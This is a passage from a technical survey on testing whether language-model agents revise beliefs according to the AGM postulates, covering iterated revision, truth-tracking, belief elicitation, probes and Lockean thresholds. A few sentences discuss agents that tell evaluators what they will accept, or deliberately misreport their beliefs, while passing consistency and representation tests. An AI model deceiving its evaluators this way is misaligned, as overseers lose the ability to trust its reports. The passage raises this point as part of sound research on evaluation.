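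The counterexample to C2 is harder to dismiss. Two fair coins lie in two boxes. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert reports that coin 2 shows heads. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then contradict them. Carla says that coin 1 shows tails, and Dora says that coin 2 does. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, says that coin 1 shows heads. It seems obvious that coin 1 shows heads and coin 2 tails, since Elmer has not contradicted Dora. But Elmer's report is incompatible with Carla and Dora's combined report that both coins show tails, so C2 requires the agent to respond as if Carla and Dora had never spoken and go back to believing that both coins show heads. Stalnaker argues that C2 makes the agent take back the whole of an overturned message when only part of it is in doubt.

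Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, reply that the story leaves out how the reports depend on each other. They build a probability model in which the agent learns that a witness *said* something, and each witness errs independently with a small probability that is a power of some number γ. The exponents of γ in the resulting odds behave like Spohn's ranks:

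| | Both heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After Alice and Bert | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After Carla and Dora | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After Elmer | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The agent reaches the intuitive answer. C2 does not apply, because "Carla said tails" is compatible with "Elmer said heads". In a second version of the model, the two reports at each stage tend to be either both right or both wrong, perhaps because Carla and Dora used the same method. Elmer's report then discredits Dora's as well, and the agent rightly concludes that both coins show heads, as C2 requires.

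The reply preserves C2, but Pacuit and colleagues accept that critics may not regard their model as a theory of changing beliefs at all, since one fixed set of probabilities determines every response in advance. Stalnaker concluded that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without explicitly representing information about sources.

The result also depends on what counts as one message. If the agent receives the five reports one at a time, C2 no longer links Elmer's report to Dora's, and lexicographic revision gives the intuitive answer of heads and tails. Natural revision still ends with both heads. A tester should therefore send separate facts as separate inputs, or expect some sensible agents to fail C2.

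### Learning the truth in the long run

Proponents defended all of these postulates by appealing to what seems reasonable in examples. Kevin Kelly asked whether agents that follow such rules end up with true beliefs, and found it astounding that nobody had asked before. In *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia*, Kelly (1999) showed that some methods that insist on very small changes lead to what he called inductive amnesia, in which an agent can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past.

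Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, defined precisely what it means for a revision method to lead to true beliefs. An agent considers a finite or countably infinite set of worlds, no two of which make the same observations true, and receives an endless stream of observations. The stream is sound if every observation in it is true, and complete if every true observation eventually appears in it. A method identifies a world in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, the agent eventually believes that exactly this world is actual and never changes its mind again. A set of worlds is learnable if some method of any kind identifies every world in it. A revision method is universal if, for every learnable set, some starting ordering of the worlds lets it identify every world in the set.

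They compared lexicographic revision, natural revision (which they call minimal revision) and conditioning, in which the agent permanently discards every world where the observation is false. When the stream of observations is sound and complete, conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but natural revision is not.

Their counterexample fits the server case. Suppose a log can report that the server is running or that the backup succeeded, but never reports a failure. The agent knows that at least one of the two is true, which leaves w1, w2 and w3. If w2 is actual, the only report that ever arrives is "the server is running", which is also true in w1. To settle on w2, the agent must therefore rank it ahead of w1 from the start. For the same reason, it must rank w3 ahead of w1.

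Now suppose w1 is actual and the two reports alternate. An agent that uses conditioning discards w3 after the server report and w2 after the backup report, and so finds the truth. An agent that uses natural revision moves w2 to the top after each server report and w3 to the top after each backup report, so it alternates between them forever. This is a small example of inductive amnesia. Ranking w2 ahead of w1 lets the agent correctly predict, if w2 is actual, that no report of a successful backup will arrive, but when one does arrive, the agent forgets that the server is running. An agent that initially ranked w1 first would remember both reports, but if w2 were actual, it would never find out.

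### Which starting orderings work

Even conditioning fails if the initial ordering is bad. An agent that ranks w1 first in the server example satisfies every AGM postulate but keeps a false belief forever if w2 is actual. Baltag and colleagues construct an ordering that works for any learnable set. For each world, they pick a finite set of observations that are true there, such that any other world that fits them also makes true some observation that is false in the first world. The ordering puts each world ahead of the others that fit its chosen observations. If the agent has settled on the wrong world, an observation that refutes it will eventually arrive. The choice of sets must also avoid creating cycles in the ordering. In the server example, this construction puts w2 and w3 ahead of w1.

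With infinitely many worlds, such an ordering may have no most plausible world. Suppose a disk has some number of bad sectors, and the agent can learn only upper bounds, such as "at most 40". The obvious method is to guess the lowest bound reported so far, which always leads to the true number eventually. To reproduce this method by conditioning, the agent must rank every number as less plausible than the next one up. If it ranked some number k as most plausible and the true number were larger, every true report would also be compatible with k, so the agent would never have a reason to abandon k.

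An ordering is well-founded if it has no endless series of ever more plausible worlds. A method is conservative if the agent keeps its beliefs when it observes something it already believed, as AGM agents do. Baltag and colleagues prove that no conservative method is universal if it has to start from a well-founded ordering. Grove's theorem also assumes a smallest sphere for every input, which the ordering for the disk lacks before any report has arrived. So in infinite cases, the standard AGM assumptions can prevent an agent from learning something it could otherwise have learned.

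When the agent can also observe negations, requiring a well-founded ordering does not stop conditioning and lexicographic revision from identifying every world. They succeed from any ordering without ties in which only finitely many worlds come ahead of each one. Baltag and colleagues say that natural revision still fails, but their example does not include the negations of its own observations. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) prove that natural revision succeeds in this setting if the number of worlds is finite. With negations available, some finite list of true observations then rules out every world but the actual one, so an agent that starts with all the worlds tied identifies the actual world once it has made every observation on the list.

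Baltag and colleagues also consider streams with finitely many false observations, each corrected by a later one. Conditioning fails on these streams because a single false report permanently eliminates the actual world. Lexicographic revision remains universal because the correction cancels the error. Learning A, then other things, then ¬A leaves the same ordering as learning the other things and then ¬A. Natural revision, like conditioning, is not universal. Suppose w1 is actual, all four worlds start out tied, and the agent hears that the server is stopped, then that the backup succeeded, and from then on only that the server is running. The correction makes the agent lose its belief that the backup succeeded.

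| Stream | Starting ordering | Conditioning | Lexicographic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | any | universal | universal | not universal |
| Sound and complete | well-founded | not universal | not universal | not universal |
| Sound and complete, with negations | well-founded | universal | universal | universal for finite sets of worlds |
| The same, with finitely many corrected errors | well-founded | not universal | universal | not universal |

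The last row is the most relevant to an agent that reads unreliable text. It supports lexicographic revision, assuming that every error is eventually corrected.

### Is there a penalty for breaking the postulates?

If someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, each acceptable by their own odds, that together lose them money whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. A similar argument for the AGM postulates would give testers a reason, independent of intuition, to care when an agent violates them.

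For some violations it is easy to construct one. Take the agent from the last section that prefers w2 to w3, w3 to w4, and w4 to w2, and suppose it will stake $11 to win $10 on anything it would believe. It accepts three bets, each of which is off unless its condition is met:

- on w2, if exactly one of p and q is true
- on w3, if the server is stopped
- on w4, if the backup failed

In each of w2, w3 and w4, the agent wins one bet, loses another and ends up $1 down. In w1, all the bets are called off. The agent therefore cannot gain, and is certain to lose once it is clear that p and q are not both true.

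Other violations do not let a bookmaker exploit the agent. Suppose an agent gives p a probability of 75%, but only 50% if the backup failed. It might reasonably believe p at first and suspend judgement on learning that the backup failed. If it had no view about the backup beforehand, it has broken Vacuity, even though its odds are coherent.

The argument would apply more widely if belief meant practical certainty. Pacuit and colleagues prove that, with finitely many worlds, a way of revising K satisfies AGM exactly when it amounts to conditioning a probability function that may take infinitely small values. On this account, the agent believes whatever has a probability infinitely close to 1. An agent that would stake any sum on p, and still gave a failed backup a real chance, would lose money by breaking Vacuity. But few agents should bet like that on ordinary beliefs. In 1990, Doyle judged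 theories of revision by an economic standard based on the agent's preferences and concluded that they demanded more than rationality requires.

The results on learning also don't show that breaking the postulates generally makes an agent worse at finding the truth. An agent could break every postulate for its first thousand messages, then go back to a good starting ordering, condition on everything it had heard, and still identify the actual world in the limit. Natural revision, meanwhile, satisfies all eight postulates but fails to find the truth in cases where other methods succeed.

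## Attributing beliefs to a system that stores no list of them

The tests described so far take the agent's beliefs as given. A language model stores no list of its beliefs, so the tester needs an elicitation procedure, a way to turn the model's words, internal activity or actions into a statement of what it believes. The postulates then apply to the beliefs that the procedure attributes to the model, including any it attributes wrongly.

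### Where the beliefs might be

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. The model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as such a model placed in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting, with lasting memory. A tester can therefore look for beliefs in at least four places.

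| Place | Example | How the tester reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Backups often fail for routine reasons. | Ask a fresh copy that has seen no other text. |
| Context (the text now in front of the model) | This morning's log reports a successful backup. | Ask at the end of the conversation. |
| External memory | A saved note says the server moved on Tuesday. | Open the file. |
| Actions | The agent restarts the server. | Watch, and work back to the belief. |

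The four can disagree. A saved note makes no difference to an agent that never opens the file, and an agent may say the server is running and restart it anyway.

A tester's messages change a model's context but not its weights. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, distinguish this from training, which changes the weights. They think it may be reasonable to expect some stability of belief within a conversation, but hesitate to demand any during training.

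Philosophers also disagree about who the believer is. It could be the model with its weights, one instance of it (the model together with a particular text), or something in between, such as the model while it plays a certain character. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two copies that begin with the same prompt and reason separately may therefore hold different beliefs by the time they answer. A tester who wants a single starting belief set should save the agent after any opening reasoning and send every message to a copy of that saved state.

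### Arational or irrational

A toaster has no contradictory beliefs, but only because it has no beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls such a thing arational, because norms of rationality do not apply to it. An irrational system is one that breaks norms that do apply to it. A low score on an AGM test is therefore evidence of irrationality only if the norms apply to the system tested.

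Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model's internal states are not beliefs during the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict how texts continue. They reason that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. At this stage, the model's internal states only need to help with prediction, whether or not they represent the world truly. Even a detailed internal model of the world would be no worse for being false if it predicted the text well.

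They also see no reason for these states to be consistent, because the training text contains contradictions, whereas the world that people learn from does not. If half the posts in a forum say that the backup succeeded and half say that it failed, a good predictor should give weight to both.

Further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and truth can become part of what those states are for. A norm of consistency then applies, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Hofweber and colleagues think that training on text chosen for its truth, or a proper connection to a camera, could have the same effect. They admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be a weaker connection to truth than the argument needs.

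Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we cannot infer what a system does from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people keep track of the truth in some areas because it is useful. A model trained only to predict text might do so for the same reason. On their view, a tester has to examine the role a state plays in the model now, while for Hofweber and colleagues the training history matters too. The models most people talk to have had training beyond text prediction.

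An inconsistency in such a model is still hard to interpret. Training the model to be truthful favours consistent answers, but its earlier training to imitate text may favour inconsistent ones, so a contradiction might be either a failure of rationality or a successful imitation of inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by training models from scratch on text whose consistency the experimenter controls.

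They also limit their conclusion to beliefs held at one time. They argue that norms for changing beliefs do not yet apply to most language models, because nobody has made clear what counts as evidence for a model and because retraining or editing changes its beliefs from outside. Taken strictly, this argument would leave little of AGM to test in those models beyond Closure and Consistency.

That seems too strict for a test that uses saved copies. The answers all show how one state of the agent would respond to different messages, so the test concerns dispositions the agent has at the same time. The aim of believing what is true also gives some support to requiring a single ordering. The agent from the section on finite records prefers w2 to w3, w3 to w4, and w4 to w2. Whichever of those worlds is actual, two of the agent's three messages are true, and it finds the actual world after exactly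 one of them. If the chances of the three worlds are 50%, 30% and 20%, an agent that ranks them in that order finds the actual world after an average of 1.3 of the two true messages. Some ordering does better than the circular preferences whenever the chances are not all equal.

### Measuring belief by assent

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read off credence, the strength of a belief as a number from 0 to 1. The tester asks "Is it the case that p?" and looks at the probabilities the model gives to possible replies. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed", and let ds(p) be the total for replies that dissent. Then:

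cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The division leaves out replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. For practical purposes, the tester can count only "yes" and "no". Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because it is a separate question whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

Suppose that a model gives these probabilities in the server case:

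| Is it the case that ... | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the backup succeeded? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| the backup failed? | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A tester who counted any credence above one half as a belief (the next section discusses such thresholds) would record that the model believes both q and ¬q. The formula is consistent with either a real contradiction in the model's beliefs or a tendency to agree with whatever it is asked. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately do not require that assent to ¬p equal dissent from p, since a believer can fail to be rational in this way. The tester could average the two questions, which gives q a credence of 0.575, but this would remove any real contradiction along with the bias. It is better to ask similar pairs of questions on subjects where the model should have no opinion. If those credences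 also add up to 1.35, the excess is probably a general tendency to agree.

The method measures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they say it fails for a model that can lie. Training a model to be honest does not fully remove this problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Developers can give feedback only on questions whose answers they can evaluate. On those questions, an agent that reports its beliefs gives the same answers as one that predicts what the evaluator would accept, so training cannot distinguish them. Their answers may differ later, on questions where the evaluator is mistaken.

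A consistency test can miss this as well. Suppose the evaluator trusts the server's log and the agent knows that the log is corrupt. If the agent answers as the evaluator would, its answers may follow the evaluator's plausibility ordering through every revision and satisfy all eight postulates.

### Standards for reading beliefs from inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the network. A tester can do this with a probe, a small separate program that uses numbers from inside the model, taken while it processes a sentence, to classify whether the model treats that sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether the probe has found something like a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

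| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. |
| Coherence | They are consistent with each other, cover logical combinations of sentences, and do not change when the wording does. |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for cities, numbers, plants and other subjects. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output. |

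Accuracy is not sufficient, because many other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. In earlier work, the two tested probes that other researchers trained on plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had learned something other than truth.

A tester can check coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence alone is too weak a test, though, because things other than the system's beliefs also pass it. The sentences true in some imaginary world are consistent with each other, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the sentences most Westerners believe are consistent enough to pass current tests. The AGM postulates have the same weakness,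 since any ordering of the possible worlds satisfies them. A model told to answer as a gloomy engineer might stay in character throughout and pass, but the tester would have measured the engineer's beliefs rather than the model's.

A tester therefore also needs evidence that the system uses the information it represents. The usual method is to alter the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried this with an agent that had to collect a key and reach a goal on a small map drawn in text. When they gave the agent a piece of reasoning copied from another decision, its choice of action followed that reasoning. Editing the internal activity from which probes could read the agent's situation had much less effect, so there is little evidence that this information controlled what the agent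 did.

### Coherence as a condition of having beliefs

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how to work out a complete stranger's beliefs from their behaviour and speech. Both held that the interpreter has to assume from the start that the stranger's beliefs are largely coherent. If a translation makes the stranger contradict themselves in every sentence, it is probably wrong, and if no translation does better, there may be no beliefs to find. In 2025, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, similarly argued that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

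The test looks circular because an agent must be largely coherent to count as having beliefs at all. We therefore learn little when an agent with beliefs passes. An agent that fails badly does not count as having beliefs, so its failure cannot show that it revises them irrationally. The test could then detect arational systems and slightly irrational ones, but never severely irrational ones.

One can reply that the condition requires only a largely coherent pattern, which leaves room for some failures. If an agent answers fifteen of the sixteen questions about the server and the backup consistently and gets one wrong, the other fifteen give us good reason to attribute a belief to it and to count the odd answer as a mistake. Current models seem to behave roughly like this. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' credences were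 rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. Smolin and Wilder asked each model sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in medicine, social science and the game of Werewolf, and tried to predict some answers from a single degree of belief inferred from the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which on Goldstein and Lederman's account are poorer candidates for having beliefs at all.

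An AGM tester can measure the background in a similar way, by counting how many answers would have to change before some ordering fits. The count needs a baseline because, with seven worlds and a forced choice within each of the 21 pairs, the best ordering always matches at least 14 answers, however the agent chose them. A match of 70% is therefore not evidence of a coherent background.

It also helps to have evidence, apart from the revisions under test, that the agent has beliefs. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) argues that coherence alone leaves out important parts of rationality, and describes two further constraints from Davidson, charity and triangulation. Charity means assuming that the other person is mostly right about ordinary matters, and triangulation means checking their responses and one's own against a shared world. A tester could check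 that the agent answers simple questions correctly and acts on the answers before testing how it revises its beliefs. An agent could meet these conditions and still revise in a circle, because the circle appears only when several revisions are compared.

Charitable interpretation becomes a problem if the tester applies it to the revisions being tested. A tester who tries ten elicitation procedures and keeps the one that gives the most consistent answers has selected for a passing result. The tester should therefore choose the procedure before the test, using questions that aren't in it.

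### When answers and actions give different verdicts

Any ordering that the representation theorem supplies summarises the agent's responses under one elicitation procedure. Another procedure may give a different ordering or no ordering.

Suppose an agent initially believes p, "the server is running", and q, "the backup succeeded". A tester gives one message to each of three copies of the agent, asks them what they believe, and watches what they do.

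| The copy learns | Its answer | Its action | World inferred from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one of p and q is true | running, backup failed (w2) | reruns the backup | w2 |
| the server is stopped | stopped, backup succeeded (w3) | restarts the server | w3 |
| the backup failed | running, backup failed (w2) | restarts the server and reruns the backup | w4 |

The agent's answers fit the ordering w2, w3, w4, but the worlds inferred from its actions form a cycle, which no ordering fits. The agent would therefore pass a test based on its answers but fail one based on its actions.

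The second tester may be wrong, because an action also depends on what the agent wants. In w4 there is no backup, and rerunning the backup on a stopped server would achieve nothing, so a restart may be worthwhile even if w4 is unlikely. In w3 a good backup already exists and a restart can wait. So the agent could believe what it says and still act this way. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could recover stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, partly because models did little except produce text and partly because it was unclear whether they had preferences. Agents now run commands and pursue long tasks, which gives a tester much more behaviour to study, but the agents' preferences are still hard to establish.

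*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compare an agent's reports with its decisions without knowing its preferences. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had used, then among patients with the same stated probability, the diagnosis should not help predict who had the condition. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, though the effect was small for the strongest models. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the prediction error by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

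Yamin and colleagues also prove a representation theorem. If the decisions add no information, and shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises, the data fit some nearly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. They stress that meeting these conditions does not prove that the model holds the belief, and that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could meet them while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

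A model's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to its beliefs than its choices are. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages and name the feature that mattered most. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80% of the time, but the feature it identified as decisive matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists of stable patterns in outward behaviour, they conclude that the models have a weak, "superficial" kind of belief. The gap suggests that, to test which of two beliefs is more entrenched, it is safer to give the agent information that conflicts with holding both and see which it gives up than to ask it in advance.

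The beliefs attributed to an agent can also depend on when they are measured. In the map experiment by Okcu and colleagues, probes identified the agent's exact square 35% of the time before it reasoned and 13% of the time afterwards, yet its actions fitted the later readings better. On average, its preferred move changed six times before it settled. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. This looks like a conflict between belief and action, although the report and the move came from separate runs. Their overall measure of the conflict is less reliable because it depends on an estimate of the agent's preferences that predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Guessing among four directions would predict 25%.

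Even a procedure that estimates beliefs correctly on average can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models choose series of chemistry and biology experiments. To estimate each model's beliefs, they had another model read its written reasoning and assign probabilities to the options, and they separately used a formula to infer probabilities from the experiments it chose. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76, so each accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in the other. Under both estimates, the models reacted too strongly to new data by a Bayesian standard (the next section explains such tests).

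Akke and colleagues then applied the same analysis to a simulated agent that updated perfectly, but added random errors to the readings of its beliefs. This agent also appeared to overreact, because a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, and the agent then seems to have lost confidence it never had. Correcting for the errors removed the effect in the simulated agent, but the real models still overreacted. An AGM tester can take the same precaution by repeating the earlier calculation of how often random errors produce a cycle, using the error rate seen in repeated runs.

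The software that carries out an agent's commands and decides what it sees of the outcome, often called a harness, can also affect the beliefs the agent reports. In *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, Yi and Song (2027) compared six harnesses using the same model, coding tasks and questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's reported beliefs under the other five harnesses differed from those under the plainest one by about 0.4 to 0.5. Much of this difference came from two components, the recommended next action and the list of constraints, which differed by close to the maximum from the first step onward. The remaining components (the state of the task, the cause of failure and numerical forecasts) differed by 0.13 to 0.26.

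Some of these differences are reasonable. For example, one harness lets a risky command fail and shows the error, while another blocks the command and reports the block. The two agents receive different information, so AGM does not require them to reach the same beliefs. A tester who changes the harness between two revisions has also changed the input, so results that do not fit a single ordering do not show that the agent is inconsistent.

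## Degrees of belief and the threshold for believing

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, but a language model's degree of belief in a claim is measured as a number, either by adding up the probabilities of assenting replies or by asking the model for a percentage. Before applying the postulates, the tester has to decide which numbers count as beliefs. The usual rule is to count a claim as believed when its probability is above a threshold, but under this rule even an agent with perfectly coherent probabilities can violate some of the postulates.

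The philosopher Richard Foley named the rule the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. An agent that follows it believes A exactly when its credence in A is at least some threshold t. The threshold must be above one half, or an agent that gave A and ¬A equal credence would believe both.

A Bayesian agent revises by conditioning, and scales up the credences of the remaining worlds in proportion. After it learns E, its credence in X is P(X | E) = P(X ∧ E) / P(E). Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, combine this step with the threshold and call the result Lockean revision:

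K\*E = {X : P(X | E) ≥ t}

### Closure, the lottery and the preface

Suppose an agent knows nothing about the server or the backup, gives each of the four worlds a credence of 25%, and has a threshold of 75%. It believes "p or q", which is true in w1, w2 and w3, and "p or not q", which is true in w1, w2 and w4. Together these imply p. But p is true only in w1 and w2, so the agent gives p a credence of 50% and does not believe it, which violates Closure. The agent also believes two more sentences of the same kind, each false in just one world. No world makes all four sentences true, so the agent's beliefs are inconsistent even though its credences obey the laws of probability.

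This is a small version of the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone with a threshold of 99% believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one will win. In Makinson's preface paradox, an author likewise believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99% sure of each, the chance of at least one mistake is 95%.

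Any threshold below 100% leads to the lottery paradox if the lottery is large enough. Gärdenfors proved that an agent that believes only what it is certain of satisfies the six basic postulates for every input to which it gave some credence. But such an agent believes very little. Foley concluded that rational beliefs need not be consistent, because requiring consistency pushes people towards believing only near-certainties. Shear and Fitelson agree. If they are right, a tester who marks an agent down for every failure of Closure is penalising it for having many well-supported beliefs.

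Some probabilities avoid the problem. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) proves which ones do, for agents that give every world some credence. Such an agent's beliefs satisfy Closure exactly when each world where its least probable belief, ψ, holds is more likely than all the worlds where ψ is false put together. All the agent's other beliefs then follow from ψ. If ψ is true in n worlds, the agent's credence in ψ must exceed n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten worlds. When all the worlds are equally likely, as in the example above, the only thresholds that work are so high that the agent believes only logical truths. A tester who has a model's credences for each world can check this condition in advance and predict which failures of Closure will come from the threshold.

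### A perfect Bayesian that fails Vacuity

The second conflict arises even when the agent's beliefs are closed and consistent. Suppose the agent has a threshold of 80% and has ruled out w3 because a backup cannot succeed on a stopped server.

| | w1: running, succeeded | w2: running, failed | w4: stopped, failed | Credence that the server is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
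| After "the backup failed" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent initially believes that the server is running. Its credence that the backup succeeded is 50%, so it has no belief about the backup, and the news is compatible with everything it believes. Vacuity therefore requires it to keep its belief about the server. But updating by Bayes' rule lowers its credence that the server is running to 60%, which is below the threshold, so it gives up that belief.

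The result holds even if the agent isn't certain of the news. If it becomes only 80% sure that the backup failed, and keeps the ratio of its credences in w2 and w4 the same, its credence that the server is running still falls, to 68%. Philosophers call this way of updating Jeffrey conditionalization. Flaminio and colleagues use a closely related method to change an agent's beliefs as little as possible while making it believe the new information.

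A defender of AGM can say that this agent should never have believed outright that the server was running, since it took seriously a possibility that would undermine the belief. That reply is less convincing in Shear and Fitelson's own example. An urn holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square, and the agent's threshold for belief is 85%. Before drawing an object, the agent believes "if the object is red, it is a circle". This is false only of the red square, so the agent's credence in it is 90%. When the agent learns that the object is red, that credence falls to two thirds. It would be strange to insist that the agent keep the belief, since most of the original 90% came from the chance that the object was black.

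Shear and Fitelson show that Lockean revision always satisfies Success, Inclusion and Extensionality. Inclusion holds because an agent's credence in "if E, then X" is never lower than P(X | E), so an agent that believes X after learning E must already have believed the conditional. Defenders of Inclusion say the same about anyone prepared to infer X from E. The result is still surprising, since Bayesian agents are supposed to learn things that don't follow logically from what they knew.

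### When AGM and probability agree

Under AGM, an agent that learns something it already believes loses no beliefs. A Lockean agent, which believes any proposition whose credence reaches a threshold, can break this rule if its beliefs are not closed under logical consequence. If the threshold is low, it can also reverse a belief. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and the agent gives 20% to the server running and the backup having succeeded, 40% to the server running and the backup having failed, and 40% to the server being down and the backup having succeeded. It then believes that the server is running and that the backup succeeded, each at 60%. When it learns that the server is running, its credence that the backup failed rises from 40% to 67%, so it now believes that the backup failed.

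Shear and Fitelson prove that when the threshold t is above 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, an agent that believes both X and E cannot come to believe ¬X by learning E. Because the agent believes both, P(X | E) is at least (2t − 1)/t. To come to believe ¬X, it would need P(X | E) to be 1 − t or less. The first quantity is greater than the second exactly when t² + t > 1, that is, when t is above 0.618. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) examines five principles that follow from AGM and reports that Lockean agents obey only the one that rules out this kind of reversal.

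Shear and Fitelson compare Lockean revision with AGM and find that an agent with closed and consistent beliefs always satisfies Vacuity if its threshold t is 0.618 or lower. Closure requires each world the agent leaves open to have a credence above 1 − t, which is at least 0.38, so it can leave open at most two. If it leaves open two, all the other worlds together have a credence below 2t − 1. When the news eliminates one of the two, the other has a credence above (1 − t)/t, which is at least t and therefore enough for belief. This result is of limited use to a tester, because 0.618 is a low threshold for belief and the guarantee covers only news compatible with what the agent already believes.

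*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski 2025) sets out Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, in which belief requires more than a high credence. A set of worlds is stable if its credence would stay above a fixed level, here one half, after the agent learned anything compatible with at least one world in the set. In the 80% example, the set of w1 and w2 is stable, because even the worst news, that the backup failed, leaves its credence at 60%. With finitely many worlds, the stable sets are nested, so they form a system of Grove's spheres. An agent can then revise as AGM requires by falling back on the smallest stable set compatible with the news.

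In the server case, this agent keeps its belief that the server is running and so satisfies Vacuity. But it now holds that belief at 60%, although it first needed 80% to do so. Mierzewski sees no clear reason to call this shift in threshold rational unless one already accepts AGM. The alternative is to condition on the news and always adopt the smallest stable set afterwards. This also satisfies Vacuity, but it can break Inclusion. If the credences of w1, w2 and w4 are 40%, 30% and 30%, only the set of all three is stable, so the agent believes only what it is certain of. On learning that the server is running, it raises w1 to 57% and concludes that the backup succeeded, although it had not believed "if the server is running, the backup succeeded". Mierzewski notes that no plausibility ordering can represent such revisions.

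Ideally, an agent would reach the same beliefs whether it updated its credences and then applied its rule for believing, or applied the rule first and then revised the resulting beliefs. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proved that no rule meeting a few minimal conditions achieves this with AGM revision.

Lin and Kelly gave up AGM and proposed a rule based on odds, which rejects any world that is too unlikely compared with the most likely one. Suppose an agent rejects a world when another is more than twice as likely. In the 80% example, the agent first rejects w4 and believes that the server is running. After the backup fails, w2 is only one and a half times as likely as w4, so the agent leaves both open and gives up the belief. Its beliefs are always closed and consistent. It is also one of the agents with vague rankings that Booth and Varzinczak studied, with a range of the same width for every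 world on a logarithmic scale, so it can break only Vacuity and Subexpansion. Shear and Fitelson point out the drawback that the agent can believe something very improbable. If one world has a credence of 2% and 980 others have 0.1% each, it rejects all 980 and believes that the 2% world is the actual one.

A tester can avoid much of this conflict by asking which of the remaining worlds is the most likely, instead of what the agent believes. A coherent Bayesian's answers then follow a single ordering, by probability, and satisfy all eight postulates. But the same agent can fail the cycle test if it is allowed to decline to answer. Suppose its credences in w1 to w4 are 82%, 10%, 6% and 2%, and its threshold for belief is 80%. When only w2 and w4 remain, it chooses w2, which now has a probability of 83%. It suspends judgement between w2 and w3, and between w3 and w4. These answers form a cycle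 with one strict preference, so no ordering fits them. Forced choices make the test easier to pass by luck, as the section on finite records showed, so the tester has to ask more questions.

### Bayesian tests of models that answer without reasoning
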